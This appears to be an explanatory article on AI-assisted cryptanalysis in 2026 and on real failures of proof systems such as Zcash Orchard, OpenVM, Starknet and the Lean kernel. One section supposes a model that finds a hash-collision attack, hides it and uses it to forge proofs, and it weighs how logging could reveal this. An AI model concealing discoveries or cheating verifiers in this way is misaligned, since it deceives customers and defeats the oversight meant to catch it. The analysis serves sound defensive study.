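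Two follow-up results, on versions of ciphers with fewer rounds, were larger improvements. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps. Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, where published attacks needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

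Of the items on Anthropic's list, the hash function Poseidon matters most directly to proof systems. Its designers built it from additions and multiplications in a finite field, so a prover needs far fewer gates to show that it computed a hash correctly than it would with SHA-256. Mythos improved the known attacks on Poseidon by a factor of less than ten, and did about the same for attacks on the older hash function SHA-1. A tenfold improvement would remove 3.3 bits of security, so a smaller one would not endanger a function with a margin of dozens of bits.

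### How often do models succeed?

Anthropic chose its own targets and reported its strongest results, so those results don't show how often such attempts work. Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, built a benchmark of 191 cryptanalysis tasks to measure this. Most of the targets are losing entries from NIST's competitions, so they are real designs with weaknesses that nobody planted.

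The model gets a scheme's source code and documentation and has to submit a program that breaks the scheme. A referee holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The referee then reruns the program with fresh secrets, so the model gets no credit for a plausible explanation that doesn't work.

| Targets | Results of the five models |
|---|---|
| 49 schemes with a known practical attack | 32 to 42 broken |
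| 142 schemes without a known practical attack, at full strength | 6 to 12 broken |
| Weakened versions of those 142 schemes | 24 to 61 broken |

The models may have remembered some of the known attacks from their training data. But when Fluri and colleagues examined the records of successful attempts on these schemes, they often found that the models had exploited a different weakness or used a variant of the published attack.

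Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a new way to recover the full 128-bit key of a cipher called SpoC, using the same two queries. Mythos 5 also found a new attack on the encryption scheme KINDI, which exposed an error in the scheme's published security proof. A security proof therefore doesn't rule out such attacks, since people can make mistakes in the proof as well as in the design.

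The figures for schemes without a known practical attack need careful interpretation. A few of the full-strength breaks exploit vague specifications rather than the underlying mathematics. Fluri and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, one of the five tested models, propose the parameters for most of the weakened versions, and the weakening sometimes introduced flaws that the models exploited. Many of the broken schemes had also received little attention from experts.

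None of the benchmark's tasks targets SHA-256, Poseidon, discrete logarithms or pairings. The benchmark shows that models can now break real designs that nobody had publicly broken, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to break the assumptions that most arguments use.

### Lattices in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for problems on *structured* lattices, whose grids follow a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on such lattices.

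Anthropic's announcement, as ACS quotes it, says the method works only for keys much larger than those in use, and that on real keys it is far slower than existing attacks. It also says the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Two days later, Anthropic nevertheless signed the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), in which eight companies urge organisations to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible.

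The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, had received drafts two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time for a fixed number of structured components as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. The notation hides a constant c in the exponent, and in this case c makes all the difference. ML-KEM uses n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the running time is roughly

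256^(8c) = 2^(64c)

With c = 1 this would be 2⁶⁴, a serious concern if large quantum computers existed. With c = 16 it would be 2¹⁰²⁴. The review group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even on the smallest versions of the two standards. It also expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to attack real systems.

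The other three papers strengthen the case for *unstructured* lattices, which are slower but give attackers less to exploit. Anthropic reported no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice schemes.

Designers of lattice-based arguments usually also choose structured lattices, to keep commitments small. The new algorithm breaks none of these systems at practical sizes, but it weakens one reason for choosing them, which was that they seemed safe from quantum computers.

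A footnote in the review group's assessment also reports that OpenAI has refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, and that this led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. The hypothesis states that deciding whether certain logical formulas have a solution takes time exponential in the number of variables. Theorists had used it for 25 years to argue that problems are hard. A refutation can still leave cryptography intact, because an algorithm can be slightly faster than exponential and still take longer than the age of the universe on real keys. But it would show that AI can overturn a belief about hardness that most experts shared.

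### The rumours about RSA

One of the assumptions behind the first arguments of the 1980s was that large numbers are hard to factor. RSA encryption relies on the same assumption. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, which uses 617-digit numbers and protects much of online banking.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces part of the rumour to two posts. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis but said it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's new website, which many people took as a hint. The same day Elon Musk responded to a claim about RSA-2048 by saying he had "heard this from a few people". By 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency was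 examining the claim, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026).

The results Anthropic published that evening concern lattices and do not affect RSA. No AI company has claimed to have broken RSA-2048, and nobody has produced the factors of an RSA-2048 number, which anyone could check by multiplying them. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that experts agreed there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

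In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA (the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems) and two other agencies said that AI companies have disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies see no immediate and widespread threat but do not name the affected schemes.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice results. The NSA spoke of several companies, and its guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged. The agency tells operators of classified systems to remove several older methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but doesn't say that anyone has weakened them. It also accepts RSA with 3,072-bit numbers as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if it believed someone had a fast general method of factoring.

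Progress against RSA has been more modest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a 23 November paper in which researchers used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. The attack still needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. TRT Haber's *Anthropic gelişmiş veri koruma şifrelemesini kırdığını açıkladı* quotes Aaronson as saying that if ordinary computers can break RSA, he is almost certain that AI will discover how.

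### Has any assumption behind a deployed argument fallen?

As of early December 2026, nobody had published a practical way to find SHA-256 collisions, or to compute discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer in the groups that arguments commonly use. Nor had anyone published a practical attack on the problems behind pairings or on lattice problems at recommended sizes. NIST (2026) examined Anthropic's results and remains confident in its new standards. However, the agencies' statement mentions unnamed discoveries, which are a reason not to make a stronger claim.

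In 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved a different kind of assumption, the strongest form of a conjecture about *Reed–Solomon codes*. Many hash-based arguments use these codes, which turn data into the values of a polynomial so that errors spread over many places. Some designers relied on the conjecture to decide how many places the verifier should read. The disproof doesn't provide a practical way to forge a proof, but those designers must either have the verifier read more places or claim a lower security level.

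Attackers can also exploit bugs in circuits and code without touching any assumption.

### A break that nobody hears about

People who want statistical soundness worry most about a model that finds an attack and does not reveal it. Suppose a model learns to find SHA-256 collisions efficiently and uses them to cheat in Kilian's protocol by building a Merkle tree that it can open in two ways. The verifier sees only one value per position, each with a valid path to the root. The exchange looks exactly like an honest one, so the verifier has no reason to stop using the protocol.

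The makers of Flame, spy software discovered in 2012, used a collision attack on the hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature. Researchers already knew that MD5 was weak, but this version of the attack was new to them. Windows computers accepted the signature as genuine, and researchers discovered the forgery only when they analyzed the malware.

If a customer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model knows a secret attack and would use it, then by that estimate a false claim from the model has at least about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, even if the protocol's documented soundness error is 1/2¹²⁸. Choosing a higher security level reduces this risk only if it also makes the secret attack harder. With a statistically sound proof, the customer doesn't need to estimate what the model knows.

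The customer could ask the model whether it has found anything, but a "no" would be weak evidence that it hasn't. In the AES experiment, Anthropic found that Claude barely tried at first and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher pushed it several times to look for new ideas, it found the faster attack within days. According to Anthropic, the model had believed the task was impossible, so it was not concealing an attack. But a model that was concealing one could have written the same report.

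A model would probably find it hard to keep an attack secret. Searching for one takes effort, and the AES attack took about a billion tokens of output. A company that logs what its models do could notice a search of that size, although future searches might need fewer tokens, or the model might come across an attack while doing legitimate research. Other models might also find the same attack, as happened with SpoC, and the first model's advantage would then last only until a more honest or better supervised model found it too.

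To exploit the attack, the model also has to influence the proof. For an execution claim, the provider's software normally builds the proof from the recorded computation, and the model has no part in it. A model that only writes text cannot replace that software. The risk is greater if an AI agent administers the servers or writes the proving software, or if the provider wants to cheat and asks its model for an attack.

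The verifier can look for evidence outside the protocol. It could rerun a random sample of the computations, which would expose false execution claims no matter how the prover had forged the arguments. Customers could also compare the openings they received from a long-lived commitment, because two different openings of the same position would reveal a collision. Neither method helps much against a prover that cheats only once.

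### How well do the replies hold up?

Every AI model runs on a finite number of chips, which makes the generic attack on SHA-256 unrealistic because it needs at least hundreds of billions of times more computation than is available. But a prover with limited computing power could still break an argument's assumptions by using a better algorithm. Better algorithms already let anyone with an ordinary laptop find MD5 collisions.

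A more promising reply is to choose assumptions that look harder to break. Green expects ciphers to withstand attack better than public-key cryptography, which includes RSA, discrete logarithms and lattices. Cipher designers can use any structure that is quick to compute and hard to untangle, and they deliberately make it messy. Public-key schemes need a mathematical problem that is hard in general but easy for someone with a secret key, and people know only a handful of suitable ones. Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older problems to be sure that no good attacks remain. He also points out that the attack on HAWK used well-known tools more thoroughly, rather than new mathematics.

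This favours arguments based on hash functions, which need no secret key and are close relatives of ciphers. Events since Green's July post also favour them. Anthropic's November algorithm exploits the algebraic pattern in structured lattices, but Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the algorithm does not affect NIST's hash-based signature standard. The largest proofs of language models so far, Sable's and FlashProve's, also rely on hash functions. However, arguments with very short messages usually need pairings, which belong to public-key cryptography.

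But not every hash function is messy. Poseidon repeats a few simple algebraic steps because a circuit can handle them efficiently, so Green's reason for trusting ciphers applies to it less than to SHA-256. The large gains models have made against LEA and Serpent are another reason for caution, although they came only with many of the rounds removed. A designer who follows Green's reasoning would choose an older hash function with plenty of spare rounds and accept a slower prover.

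Designers can also increase the parameters. Whether that is enough depends on the attack:

| Cost of the best attack | Effect of doubling n on that cost |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | squares it |
| n^(log n), starting at n = 256 | raises it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ |
| n³ | multiplies it by 8 |

Doubling the parameters restores the security lost to an exponential attack like the one on HAWK. In the example of Kilian's protocol with 800 openings, using 64-byte hashes instead of 32-byte ones would increase the message from about one megabyte to two, which many users could accept. Larger parameters are almost useless against an attack that takes n³ steps, because the honest prover's work may grow as fast as the attacker's.

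People also have to know about an attack before they can respond to it. In advance, they can choose a generous security margin, as CIRG recommends, and design systems so they can replace a broken scheme quickly. A margin of sixty extra bits would cover many unexpected losses of security like those seen in 2026, including the 26 bits that HAWK-256 lost, but it would not have kept SIKE secure.

Defenders can also use models to search for attacks. This helped with HAWK, whose weakness came out before anyone depended on the scheme. Defenders can easily confirm a working attack by running it, but they have to trust the model if it finds nothing. They also have to be able to check theoretical results, which can take longer than finding them. Mythos needed about a week for the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. CIRG asks AI companies to publish their failed attempts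 too, with the methods they tried and the effort they spent. Such records would give designers some evidence about what models cannot do, provided that the models searched as well as they could.

### Does a later attack undo an earlier check?

For an argument to be sound, its assumption needs to hold only until the verifier has checked the argument. If a verifier checked an argument in 2026 and the prover could not find collisions then, a method discovered in 2030 does not make the claim false. Encryption has to withstand future attacks too, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them when a better attack appears. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. An encrypted medical record, for example, may need protection for decades.

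The date that matters, however, is when the prover learned of the attack, which may be long before the public hears of it. Even responsible disclosure leaves a gap. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. It shared the lattice results on 16 November and published them two weeks later. A model that hid an attack could extend this gap for months or years, and a customer would then have to work out which of the arguments accepted in that time were genuine.

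Once people can forge arguments, a file dated 2026 could be a recent forgery. Old arguments therefore also lose their value for anyone who did not see them at the time, unless there is independent evidence of their age, such as an entry in a public log that the forger could not alter.

A commitment needs protection for as long as it stays in use. Suppose a company publishes a commitment to its weights in 2026 and still proves claims about them in 2030. If it used a Merkle tree and committed honestly, changing the weights later would require finding a different input with the same hash as one already fixed in the tree. A method for finding collisions would not be enough, because it only has to find any two inputs with the same hash, which is easier. For SHA-256, blind search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a collision and about 2²⁵⁶ to match a fixed input's hash.

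A commitment based on discrete logarithms offers no such protection. Suppose the company committed to the numbers 5 and 2 as g⁵ · h², and later learns that h = g³. The commitment equals g¹¹, because 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. But 8 + 3 × 1 is also 11, so the company can open the same commitment as 8 and 1. Anyone who learns to compute discrete logarithms can do this with every commitment of this type that they know how to open, including ones they made honestly years before.

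## How have deployed proof systems failed?

In most of the failures described here, people wrote the claim down wrongly, forgot a check in the surrounding code or left a value out of a hash. In a few, the system relied on parameters that nobody had proved safe. None required factoring a large number or finding a SHA-256 collision. To see whether statistical soundness would have helped, we can ask whether the cheating prover would still have succeeded in a live interactive proof with the same constraints and code.

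### A missing constraint in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Users of its Orchard pool hold coins called notes. To spend a note, they publish a proof that the transaction follows the rules, along with a serial number called a *nullifier*, which depends on the note and a secret key. The network rejects any transaction that reuses a nullifier. Each note has only one correct key and therefore only one nullifier, so its owner can spend it only once.

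The proof has to show that the spender used the correct key. The circuit checks this by multiplying a point on an elliptic curve, called the base, by a number derived from the key, and comparing the result with part of the note's address. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the circuit let the prover supply the base as a private value. One constraint forced all copies of the base inside the multiplication to equal each other, but none made them equal the real base.

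As an example with ordinary numbers, suppose the base is 6, the address is 42, and the circuit checks that key × base = address. Only the key 7 passes. But if the prover can choose the base, the keys 14 and 21 also pass, with bases 3 and 2. In Orchard, each wrong key gave a new nullifier that looked valid, so a cheating owner could have spent the same note many times. Someone who knew the private details of another person's note could also have stolen it. Honest software always used the real base, so ordinary tests passed.

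The faulty circuit went live on 31 May 2022. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found the error on 29 May 2026, using Claude Opus 4.8 one day after its release. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that he and the model wrote a complete exploit that created counterfeit coins on a local test network. Developers blocked all Orchard transactions and reopened the pool with a corrected circuit within five days. After public disclosure on 4 June, the price of Zcash's token fell by about 50%, according to Bloomberg.

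Counterfeiters could have created any amount of Zcash inside the affected pool, but they could not have inflated the total supply, because Zcash lets no more leave each pool than has entered it. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone counterfeited, but they say cryptography alone cannot settle the question, because the zero-knowledge property hides fraudulent transactions as well as honest ones.

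An interactive proof with the same circuit would have accepted the same transactions. The prover correctly showed that some private values satisfied the constraints, but the constraints didn't enforce the rule that a note can be spent only once.

### Values that nobody checked

Circuits for neural networks can have the same kind of gap. After a multiplication, they often have to scale a number down, for example by dividing it by 16 and dropping the remainder. Circuits cannot easily do this with additions and multiplications, so the prover supplies the quotient q and the remainder s as a hint. To divide 1,000 by 16, the circuit checks that 16q + s = 1,000. The right answer is q = 62 and s = 8. If the designer forgets to require that s is less than 16, the prover can use q = 0 and s = 1,000 instead, changing the neuron's value.

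Programmers also use such hints in ordinary code, because checking a value often takes less computation than producing it. OpenVM is a *zkVM*, a system that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly without anyone designing a circuit for that program. One of its libraries checks equations between pairings, which many signatures and very short arguments need. The usual calculation ends with a slow exponentiation that removes certain factors from the result. To avoid this step, the library let the prover supply a scaling factor. The factor is harmless if it comes from a smaller field inside the main one, since the exponentiation would have turned it into 1. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that the library did not check that the factor came from the smaller field, so a cheating prover could make any false equation between pairings pass.

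The flaw, CVE-2026-46669, affected only programs that used this library, and OpenVM's developers fixed it in version 1.6.0. OpenVM's proving system worked correctly. With the faulty library, it would have accurately proved that the program ran and accepted a false equation. That proof would have established an execution claim but not a specification claim, even if the proving system were statistically sound.

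Chaliasos and Pham's AI auditor found the flaw after more than nine and a half hours. General-purpose models with simpler instructions had already examined OpenVM and labelled several problems critical or high severity, but none was exploitable. Modules that are secure on their own can be insecure when combined, and Chaliasos and Pham suspect that a zkVM's parts depend on each other too much for a model to review them separately.

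The security firm Trail of Bits found a similar error in Miden, another zkVM. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) explains that the code failed to validate an input from the prover, which could have let a malicious prover forge signatures and steal money from account holders. The signature scheme, Falcon, was not at fault. The Miden team had commissioned the review before launch. The auditors spent six months using AI agents to build tools for Miden's unusual programming language, including one that translates its code into a more readable form.

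### Values left out of the hash

With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the conversation so far. Suppose the verifier's last test is 3s + 4 = 52, where s is part of the claim and 3 and 4 depend on the challenges. If the hash covers s, changing s also changes the 3 and the 4. But if the programmer left s out of the hash, a cheating prover can compute the challenges first and then choose s = 16 to pass the test.

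*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes omissions of this kind in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The firm could make verifiers accept impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. One or two lines of code were enough to fix the problem in each system.

OtterSec gives several reasons why programmers keep making this mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave out what to hash. In a modular system, each programmer may assume that another module does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip values that seem safe to omit. Tests rarely reveal the problem because they run an honest prover. Some systems automatically hash everything the prover sends. Binius64 was designed along these lines but still failed because its verifier received the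 public inputs separately.

A code change can also break a system that was once correct. In June 2026, programmers reorganised the code of the proof system behind Starknet, a blockchain network that held about $400 million in user assets. The system uses LogUp, the method of comparing sums of fractions, and the new code no longer hashed one of these sums. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that an AI auditor found the omission shortly afterwards and used it to forge a proof of an incorrect multiplication. An earlier audit had examined a version without the error. Only an authorised prover could have exploited the error, and Starknet's developers soon fixed it.

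Interactive proofs and interactive arguments would have avoided these failures. In both, the verifier already has the claim and receives each message before it draws the next challenge, so implementers don't have to remember to hash them.

### A circuit that predicts its challenge

Hashing everything may not be enough to make a proof system safe. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements with a non-interactive protocol built on GKR, whatever hash function the designer chooses. Their version of GKR adds a commitment to the prover's private input, and it is sound when run interactively, as long as nobody can break the commitment.

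The attack uses a circuit that computes the challenge. In the non-interactive version, GKR's verifier evaluates the extension of the claimed outputs at a point z, which is a hash of the claim and the commitment to the private input. The hash function is a public program, so the circuit can compute z from the private input by computing the commitment and then the hash.

Suppose the circuit then outputs the two numbers z and z − 1. They differ by 1, so they can't both be zero, but the prover claims that they are. The extension of the true outputs is the line z − Y, and the extension of the claimed outputs is 0 everywhere. The two agree only at Y = z, which is where the verifier compares them. With z = 5, for example, the true outputs are 5 and 4, and the line 5 − Y is zero at Y = 5. After this first step, all the remaining claims are true, so the prover can answer honestly. In the interactive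 version, the verifier would draw z at random after the prover had fixed its input, so the trick would almost never work.

Including a description of the circuit in the hash does not prevent this. A circuit cannot easily contain the hash of its own description, but the prover can supply that hash as an input. Security proofs in the random oracle model do not rule out the attack either, because they treat the hash function as a black box, which a circuit cannot contain.

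The attack works only if the attacker can choose or influence the circuit, and if the protocol allows circuits large and deep enough to compute the commitment and the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that, for any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same function but lets a prover produce a valid-looking proof of that output, even if it is wrong. Because the two circuits compute the same function, testing the second one on many inputs would not reveal the vulnerability.

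Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations where the attack works "still highly contrived", but also says that the attack makes general security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transformation impossible. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, describes the attacked protocols as natural and deployed in practice. Both descriptions are fair, since the protocols are ordinary but the attack needs a circuit that nobody would write by accident. A customer who fixes the circuit for a standard neural network is therefore much less exposed to the attack than one who accepts any program an AI agent submits with a proof of its output.

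Fenzi extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved. A cheating prover can prepare a conversation that the verifier would accept, then write a program that generates a false statement to match it. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi proves that computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program restores the security of the underlying protocol. To defend against the original attack, designers can limit the depth of the circuits they accept and choose a hash function too deep for those circuits to compute. A verifier that stays online and sends its own random challenges avoids both attacks.

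### Parameters that nobody had proved safe

In a hash-based argument that uses a Reed–Solomon code, the prover might take a polynomial with a million coefficients and commit to its values at four million points. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than a million points, so their lists of values differ in more than three quarters of their positions.

A cheating prover may commit to a string that doesn't exactly match any polynomial. If the string differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of its positions, checking one random position misses the error with probability at most 1 − δ. To save work, the prover usually adds many strings together with random multipliers, and the verifier checks only the sum. This is safe only if bad strings almost never add up to something close to a valid one. *Proximity gap* theorems guarantee this for δ up to some limit.

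In this example, mathematicians have proved such a guarantee for δ up to about 1/2. Some designers relied on a conjecture that it holds almost up to 3/4. If the conjecture is true, each check misses an error with a probability of about 1/4 instead of 1/2, so about 64 checks instead of 128 are enough to reduce the probability of missing an error to 1/2¹²⁸.

In late 2025, Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen refuted strong forms of this conjecture, and Crites and Stewart did so separately. Both papers show that the guarantee fails very close to the upper limit, but the proven range is unaffected. Crites and Stewart proposed a weaker conjecture with a slightly lower limit. Under this conjecture, the example would need only about 66 checks instead of 64 in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements. Avoiding conjectures altogether requires 128 checks, which makes this part of the proof about twice as long.

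The refutations gave zkVM developers a reason to prefer proven bounds. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, set them targets of 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of 2026.

The conjecture concerned the statistically sound core of these arguments, so even for this part, the error that designers quoted depended on an unproved claim. The refutations do not affect the error bounds for Freivalds' check, sum-check and GKR, because those bounds are theorems about exact arithmetic in a finite field.

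Those theorems no longer apply if a programmer replaces the field with an unsuitable number system. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, reviewed several implementations of LaBRADOR, a lattice-based argument, and found that three were broken because of their parameters. In the worst case, soundness fell to a single bit. One unsuitable choice was to let numbers wrap around at a power of two. For example, if they wrap around at 8, then 4X is zero when X is 0, 2, 4 or 6. A polynomial of degree 1 has only one root in a field, but here 4X is zero at half of all possible challenges. An interactive proof that used the same arithmetic would be just as weak.

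Other failures come from an unfinished setup. Groth16, a pairing-based argument, needs a secret setup. zkSecurity reports that the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits both involved Groth16 verifiers whose creators had left out the last step of the setup. White-hat hackers, who break into systems to protect them, exploited one for about $1.5 million. Someone drained the other of 5 ether, Ethereum's currency. GKR has no secret setup, so it cannot fail this way.

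### What formal verification covers

Tests with an honest prover cannot reveal a missing constraint, but a formal proof can rule one out for every possible input. After the Orchard flaw, zkSecurity (2026) spent a week auditing Orchard and the software it depends on. They wrote a Lean proof that the whole main circuit enforces the Zcash rules and found no further flaw that threatened the deployed system.

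The proof has two important limits. The auditors translated the circuit into Lean by hand with help from AI, and no program checks that the translation matches the original code. They also did not write or review every specification for the circuit's smaller parts. One part, a hash function called Sinsemilla, allows a cheating prover to give a wrong result for an empty message. The error did not appear in the Lean version because the language models that translated Sinsemilla required every message to contain at least one piece. Orchard never hashes empty messages, so the error did no harm there.

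Software can do the translation instead. Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) presents a tool that extracts constraints from circuits written in the same framework as Orchard's. In August 2026, OpenVM's developers completed proofs for its circuits that compute two widely used types of hash function, Keccak and SHA-2. According to Sun's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (2026), a program extracted the constraints directly from the production code, and an AI agent then proved in Lean that any values satisfying them give the hash that the official standard defines. This theorem would be false if a necessary constraint were missing.

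Trail of Bits took a similar approach with Miden and, according to Dahlgren, produced 95 machine-checked proofs that cover a large part of Miden's core library.

Someone still has to check that the theorem expresses the intended property. The Ethereum Foundation's account of verifying another zkVM, SP1, lists the formal description of the processor among the things users have to trust. It also warns that an error in the part of Lean that translates readable statements for the kernel could make the kernel check a valid proof of the wrong statement. zkSecurity (2026) spent three weeks auditing the formal proof of Ironwood, Zcash's response to the Orchard flaw. It notes that the machine-checked proof does not show whether its assumptions are right or whether it matches the software in use.

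A proof about a circuit also does not rule out errors elsewhere in the verifier. Starknet's developers had formally verified some of their circuits, but the value missing from the hash was outside the part they had verified.

In July 2026, the Lean kernel itself wrongly accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) traces the error to how the kernel handled structures, which group several values together. The kernel did not always check that a value came from the right kind of structure. Together with a collision between short hashes that Lean uses internally, this allowed a malicious program running inside Lean to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

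Nanoda, a second, independently written checker, also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers released a fix in a test version one day after the bug report. Brossard recommends rechecking existing proofs with the corrected kernel wherever security depends on them.

As AI agents write more formal proofs, the kernel increasingly has to guard against a capable, untrusted prover. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such failures because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

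### Which failures would an interactive proof have prevented?

The last column assumes that an interactive proof had replaced the original system, with the same statement and the same surrounding code.

| Failure | Layer | Would an interactive proof have been immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Zcash Orchard | constraints | No, the false transactions satisfied them |
| OpenVM pairing library | surrounding code | No, the faulty program ran as written |
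| Miden signature check | surrounding code | No, for the same reason |
| Six systems examined by OtterSec, and Starknet | code for the Fiat–Shamir transformation | Yes, and so would an interactive argument |
| Attacks by Khovratovich and colleagues and by Fenzi | design of the Fiat–Shamir transformation | Yes, and so would an interactive argument |
| Groth16 without the last setup step | setup | Yes, if it needs no secret setup, like GKR |
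| Reed–Solomon conjecture | error bound of the core protocol | Only if its parameters rest on proven bounds |
| LaBRADOR implementations | arithmetic of the core protocol | No, if it used the same arithmetic |
| Lean kernel | the verifier's own code | No, a formal certificate is already an interactive proof |

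## Are there middle courses between the two guarantees?

Most arguments need a hardness assumption because the prover commits to something that the verifier never reads in full. A verifier that can read all of it does not need the assumption. Otherwise, the verifier can question several provers instead of one, or keep the assumption and give the prover fewer ways to break it.

### A verifier that already has the weights

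A laboratory's own security team has the model's weights, and an auditor may get access to them. A verifier with the weights can run sum-check live, as in SafetyNets by Ghodsi and colleagues. For each layer, sum-check produces a claim about the value of the weight matrix's extension at one random point. The verifier checks the claim by computing that value from its own copy of the weights, so the provider doesn't have to commit to them. The soundness error is at most 3bN/p, where b is the number of inputs in the batch, N is the number of neurons (counting the network's inputs) and p is the size of the field. With 2,048 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, this bound is about one in 38 billion.

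The verifier doesn't have to store the weights. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) gives protocols for a verifier that reads its data only once, as a stream, and these are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. An auditor could read the weight file once on the laboratory's premises and leave with only one-time tables of precomputed values, as in GKR. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights requires 24 coordinates and one value per conversation, or 200 bytes. A model with 8.6 billion weights has 512 such matrices, so the tables for a thousand conversations take about 100 megabytes, compared with 17 gigabytes for the weights. The auditor must keep the unused tables secret.

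For a language model, the provider would also have to send all the looked-up values that systems such as Sable only commit to. For 4,096 tokens, these take up at least 400 gigabytes at four bytes each. A customer can't download that much for every answer, but an auditor in the same data centre could receive it over a 100-gigabit link in about half a minute and process it as it arrives. This would still be much less work than running a model with 32 billion weights, which takes about 130 trillion multiplications for 4,096 tokens.

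The proof then holds against every prover, but only for the weights the auditor read. A laboratory that serves customers a different model can still pass, unless the auditor checks the answers customers received.

### Why a commitment that binds every prover is long

If a commitment is shorter than the committed string, several strings share the same commitment, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find them. A commitment that binds every prover therefore has to be at least as long as the string.

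A provider can make such a commitment and still keep its weights secret. With ElGamal encryption, it would encrypt each weight w as the pair gʳ and gʷ · hʳ, where g and h are public and r is a new random number. Only one weight fits each pair, so no amount of computing lets the provider change it. The verifier can raise the pairs to powers and multiply them to produce an encryption of any weighted sum of the weights. The extension's value at a random point is such a sum, and the provider opens only the encryption of that sum.

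Only the secrecy of the weights, not the soundness of the proof, now depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. At 64 bytes per pair, 8.6 billion weights take up 550 gigabytes, and the verifier must compute billions of exponentiations for each check. Every opening also reveals one weighted sum, unless the parties add a zero-knowledge step.

*New Realizations of Somewhere Statistically Binding Hashing and Positional Accumulators* (Okamoto, Pietrzak and colleagues, 2015) studies a hash that gives a little of this protection in a short message. The hash determines the string at one position, which someone chooses when setting up the hash key. Provers with limited computing power can't tell which position it is, but an unlimited prover could find it and cheat everywhere else, so this hash would not make Kilian's protocol statistically sound.

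### Keeping the argument but assuming less

A designer who wants short commitments can drop the assumptions that look weakest and rely only on hash functions. The verifier's safety may then depend on a single hash function.

To reduce this risk, the prover can hash every input with two different functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, and join the results. Two inputs with the same joined hash collide under both functions, so a cheating prover has to break both. This doubles the length of the hashes and the authentication paths.

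The joined hash is much weaker than its length suggests. Functions such as SHA-256 process a message block by block and carry a short internal state from one block to the next, which Joux (2004) exploits in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*. An attacker first finds two blocks that lead to the same state, then two more blocks that continue from there, and so on. After 128 such searches, the attacker can choose either block at each of 128 places, which gives 2¹²⁸ messages with the same hash. Among these, the attacker can expect to find two that also collide under the other 256-bit function.

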